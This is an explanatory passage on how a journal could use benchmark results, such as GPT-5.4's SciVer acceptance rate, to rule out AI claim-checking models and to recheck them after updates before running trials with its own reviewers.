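Rejecting a model because of a low score can require fewer assumptions than deploying one because of a high score. Suppose 5% of the claims the journal checks are wrong, and it wants at least half of its flags to be right. A model that catches as many errors as GPT-5.4 would then have to accept about 95% of sound claims. On SciVer, GPT-5.4 accepted 55.9% of them, with a 95% interval of 49% to 63%. Unless the journal's claims are far easier to check than SciVer's, it can rule out that setup without a trial.

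A low score doesn't necessarily rule out the model, because a more lenient prompt might raise the acceptance rate while also increasing misses. The score is convincing only if the evaluators made a reasonable effort to get good performance out of the model.

Benchmarks are also easy to repeat. When a supplier updates a model, the journal can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 items and check the claims on which they disagree. Repeating a trial with hundreds of people after every update would be impractical. A benchmark can also present the same claim with both original and altered evidence, a controlled comparison that is rarely possible with ordinary manuscripts. A journal with 20 candidate models could use such tests to discard most of them, then have its reviewers test only the remaining few on its own manuscripts.
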